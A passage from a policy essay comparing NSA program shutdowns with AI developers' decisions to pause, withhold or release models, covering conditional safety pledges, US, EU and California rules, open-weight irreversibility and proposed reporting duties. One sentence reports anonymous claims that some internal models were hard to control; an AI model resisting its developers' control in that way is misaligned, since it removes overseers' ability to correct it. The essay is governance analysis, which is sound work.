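In February 2025, by contrast, Meta published a framework that committed it to stop developing any system it judged to pose a critical risk.

The companies have a reasonable case for conditional promises. If one of several leading developers pauses alone, the others may reach the same capability a few months later, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But competition is also the most likely reason for a company to break its promise, so a promise that no longer applies when a competitor goes ahead gives the public little protection when it is most needed.

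Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for that situation. He said they had spent years stalling regulation and then used the resulting race as their excuse. He argued that competitors would have had to follow the same rules if the companies had pushed to turn their promises into law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly does this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still change the framework if they publish the new version and explain why.

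Since then, both companies have said more about slowing down. In August Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Altman later praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies had published warnings about the speed of progress in the same two weeks that they released their most powerful models and filed to go public.

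An industry-wide limit would remove the competitive reason for going ahead, so a company can sincerely support one while refusing to stop alone. Until there is such a limit, each company decides for itself whether to pause. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing under stated conditions. In November 2026 its spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

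## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

No known published study directly compares AI developers with intelligence agencies. Researchers more often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews those comparisons. Any lesson developers might take from the NSA is therefore an untested inference from two small sets of cases.

The agencies gave up programs that yielded little, broke rules, risked exposure or had a substitute. Each of these reasons applies differently to a company that sells its product.

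### Low yield

The NSA had no customers who could stop paying for its call-records program. AI developers learn much sooner whether people want a product, and they drop weak ones. In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text less than six months after launching it, because the tool was wrong too often.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organizations abandon AI systems. The researchers searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these decisions, while a shortage of money, staff or computing power contributed to four. Practitioners who answered a survey described another 12 abandoned systems, most of which had never reached users. Eleven had run into development problems, such as poor data or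 a model that performed badly, and ethical concerns played a part in only three.

The survey was tiny, and few of the systems in either group resemble a leading developer's best model. But the contrast supports the suspicion that when intelligence programs end, the endings outsiders hear about involve more scandal than the rest.

Developers are unlikely to give up a dangerous model because of low yield, since the ability that makes a model dangerous often makes it valuable too. Attackers and Anthropic's partners would have wanted Claude Mythos Preview for the same skill. The phone archive was easier to give up because it intruded on nearly everyone and gave the government little useful information.

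Financial losses could still end some products. Chappidi and Singh cite reporting that leading generative models cost far more to maintain than they earn from subscriptions. But investors will fund losses when they expect later profits, so a developer can keep an unprofitable model running for years. Its executives may also worry about missing the next advance, much as NSA officials worried about missing a plot.

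### Broken rules

The NSA gave up "about" collection because it needed a judge's approval by a deadline and could not show that it was following the rules. If the judge had done nothing, the agency's authority would eventually have run out. An American AI developer, by contrast, can release a model unless somebody acts to stop it.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order behind the voluntary review process. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. An analysis on the legal site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required approval without a statute. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argued that the order and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days later together amount to licensing. Conner reasoned that a company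 that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its models will agree to "voluntary" requests.

The testing process is as secret as much of the FISA court's work. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several officials, including the director of the NSA, to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models the process covers. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most of the companies that have read it are large. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit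 that had sued for them.

The FISA court at least applied a public statute. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the new framework covered. When a company delays a model, outsiders often cannot tell whether it did so by choice, to follow a rule, or out of fear of an order.

The European Union has more formal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. But developers do not need approval to release a model, so the Commission has to build a case before it can stop one.

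California's law on safety frameworks also requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official approves models. These duties may not last. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

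A body that could withhold approval might not do so. The FISA court let the phone program continue in 2009 because officials swore it was vital. An AI regulator would hear similar claims about national security and competition with China.

### Exposure

Publicity about what the phone archive could do hurt the NSA, but an AI developer may benefit when people learn what its model can do, even if the ability is dangerous. When Anthropic warned about Mythos, it also told customers how capable the model was.

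Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5. But PCLOB's members needed security clearances before they could examine the NSA's success stories. Problems with public models should therefore become known faster than problems with secret programs did.

Models that stay inside a company are much more like secret programs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that developers might have strong reasons to keep their best systems for themselves, and found no governance of such use at the time. California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers also publish some figures themselves, but they choose what to measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites reports of this kind from OpenAI and Anthropic on how AI is speeding up their research. The public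 had to rely on employees who spoke anonymously to a reporter for the claim that some internal models had been hard to control, just as NSA officials had spoken anonymously about the phone archive.

An AI company employee who reveals an internal problem risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, while an intelligence officer who leaks classified files risks prison. Staff also move often between competing AI companies and take what they know with them. Executives should therefore expect a serious internal problem to become known, which gives the company a reason to disclose it first. But disclosure helps only if someone reacts, and customers who depend on a model may keep paying for it after reading about an incident.

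### Replacement

All five intelligence programs that ended had at least a partial substitute that the agency controlled or could use. An AI company has a comparable substitute when it withholds a model from sale but uses it internally. It loses revenue, but its engineers keep the capability. This suggests that developers will give up releasing models more readily than training them, and the known cases fit this pattern.

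The NSA lost less by closing its domestic archive of email metadata because it could get such metadata from foreign cables. But a developer that holds back a model loses more when a rival offers a similar one, because customers leave and may not return. The Defense Department replaced Claude in this way after Anthropic refused to drop its two bans.

A halt also achieves less when others can supply the same capability. The NSA had a near-monopoly on bulk collection of Americans' phone records for intelligence, so when it stopped without a replacement, hardly anyone else could do the same thing. If one AI developer refuses to sell a capability, people may get it from another company or from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. An outsider can judge a developer's restraint only by finding out what the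 company can still do, and judging whether the public is any safer also requires finding out what everyone else can do.

### Records and weights

The NSA could stop collecting phone records, delete the ones it held and dismantle the equipment. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot get them back.

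*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it might take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Stopping people from using a published model would require monitoring a vast number of small computer systems.

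Deletion is hard to prove even for an unreleased model. Developers save many copies of a model across many machines during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because the developer might hide a copy. The NSA's inspector general faced a milder version of this problem when he tried to confirm that the agency had erased its email records. But old phone records lose value as people change numbers and contacts, whereas a stolen model keeps working.

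An agency can therefore try a program, find it inadequate and stop, although the program will have intruded on people's privacy in the meantime. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse that decision, and law is unlikely to help much afterwards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work at the right points, but that the developer has lost control. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, saw only a narrow legal path for federal regulation of such models.

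### The wider record of technological restraint

Intelligence programs are a small part of the history that people cite when they argue about slowing AI. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that restraint is common and that economic forces are weaker than people think. She listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

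AI Impacts' later *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Almost none of the intelligence cases meets this definition. The NSA gave up programs that had become a burden to the agency itself. The CIA's promise not to use vaccination programs in its operations comes closer, though the ruse had probably stopped being useful by then.

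AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three cases: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Social norms, often backed by regulation, did much to hold back all three. Regulators had good reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. In intelligence, fear of blame instead discourages officials from stopping a program. It is not settled which way blame will push AI developers, since an executive could be fired for releasing a model that causes a disaster or for letting a competitor get ahead.

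The essay's main doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits the public, but a power company cannot charge for most of that benefit, whereas AI developers can charge for what their models do. The essay also warns that norms strong enough for nuclear power might be too weak for AI if a single system could endanger the whole world.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, surveys technological restraint more broadly. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began, most ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because unbuilt machines are easy to forget, and because they assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He also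 has a longer list of about 160 candidates, but cautioned that many of them needed much more analysis.

Some apparent cases of restraint may have other explanations. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of gasoline cars, but electric cars also had poor batteries. The intelligence cases have the same weakness, since an agency can say it ended a program out of responsibility when the program didn't work.

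Maas also names features that seem to have helped people give up a technology without an agreement to do so: a long path to an uncertain payoff with no profit along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. He judged these absent or weaker in AI. A single institution controlled the NSA's phone program, the public disliked it, and it earned no money. By Maas's criteria, it was easier to give up than AI, yet the NSA ran it for 14 years.

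### Does competition make the precedents useless?

Grace was partly answering the writer Scott Alexander, who had worried that campaigns to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies. She replied that a race makes sense only if winning is worth the risk, and used a simple game to show it.

Two developers each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds, it takes 10 units from the other, unless the technology causes a disaster, in which case both lose 10. With a 50 percent chance of disaster whenever anyone builds, one developer's average results are:

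| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so both could hold back if each trusted the other to do so. But if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, a developer does better by building, and if it is above 90 percent, by holding back, regardless of what the other does. Grace made up the numbers, and her point was only that people should not assume they are in an arms race.

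The models that developers held back in 2026 mostly raised fears of hacking and other misuse. A company could expect to survive such harm, and much of it would fall on others, so its position was closer to that of a country in an ordinary arms race. Grace's argument is stronger for a system that might destroy its own developer, but only if the people in charge believe it might.

Recent work mostly accepts that one company or country cannot do much alone. Barnett writes that a state that slows its own development risks falling behind its rivals, and that lasting restraint needs international verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for global enforcement, arguing that a superintelligent system built anywhere would threaten everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors building the capacity for a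 worldwide halt but concedes that such a halt has no perfect historical analogy. The consultancy RANE, by contrast, warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that American limits on releases could hand Chinese companies a victory.

Some precedents remain useful despite competition. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that countries have limited other technologies without a global police state. A delay can also help even if a rival catches up, because it gives others time to repair software or prepare defenses. But the NSA cases offer little guidance on how to stop when a competitor won't, because the NSA rarely faced that problem.

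### Four lessons for rules on AI

The first lesson is that risky permissions should expire. The NSA ended its email program by not renewing a court order. A regulator could let a developer use a high-risk model internally for six months at a time, and decide after each period whether to renew. But renewals can become routine. The FISA court renewed the phone program for years, and collection under Section 702 continued after the law had lapsed. A deadline would be stronger if use stopped automatically without a new approval, though the developer would then have a strong incentive to call its model indispensable. Expiry would not work for published weights, because people who had downloaded them could keep using them.

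Publishing regular reviews of a capability's value would make such claims easier to test. PCLOB's case-by-case count did more to discredit the phone archive than years of argument about its legality. Revenue from an AI model shows what customers will pay, but not whether a dangerous capability is worth its risks. OpenAI could report how many software flaws its trusted testers had fixed using Astra's strongest cyber abilities, and how many attempts at misuse it had caught. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". Companies would object that such reports expose trade secrets, and they could pick flattering figures, as officials did with their 54 counterterrorism cases. Reviewers would need access to the underlying records, as well as protection from dismissal, which PCLOB's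 members turned out to lack.

Developers should also have a duty to report failures, including failures of models they have not released. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, with power to investigate serious incidents. Barnett would add legal protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Such a duty has limits, however. The NSA told the FISA court about its forbidden searches only after months of delay, and the court had to rely on the agency to find them. A reporting rule can also punish the company that looks hardest for problems. Regulators could treat a prompt report more leniently than a late one, but if they are too lenient, companies will report failures instead of preventing them.

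The last lesson is to give developers credit when they end something, so that they do not feel compelled to defend every product, as Adam Klein feared agencies would defend every program. But companies want good publicity more than the NSA did, and they could earn it while giving up little, by renouncing products that were losing money or capabilities they planned to keep using internally. Before praising a developer, governments and customers should therefore ask for evidence showing what it gave up, whether it still uses the capability, and how easily it could start selling it again.
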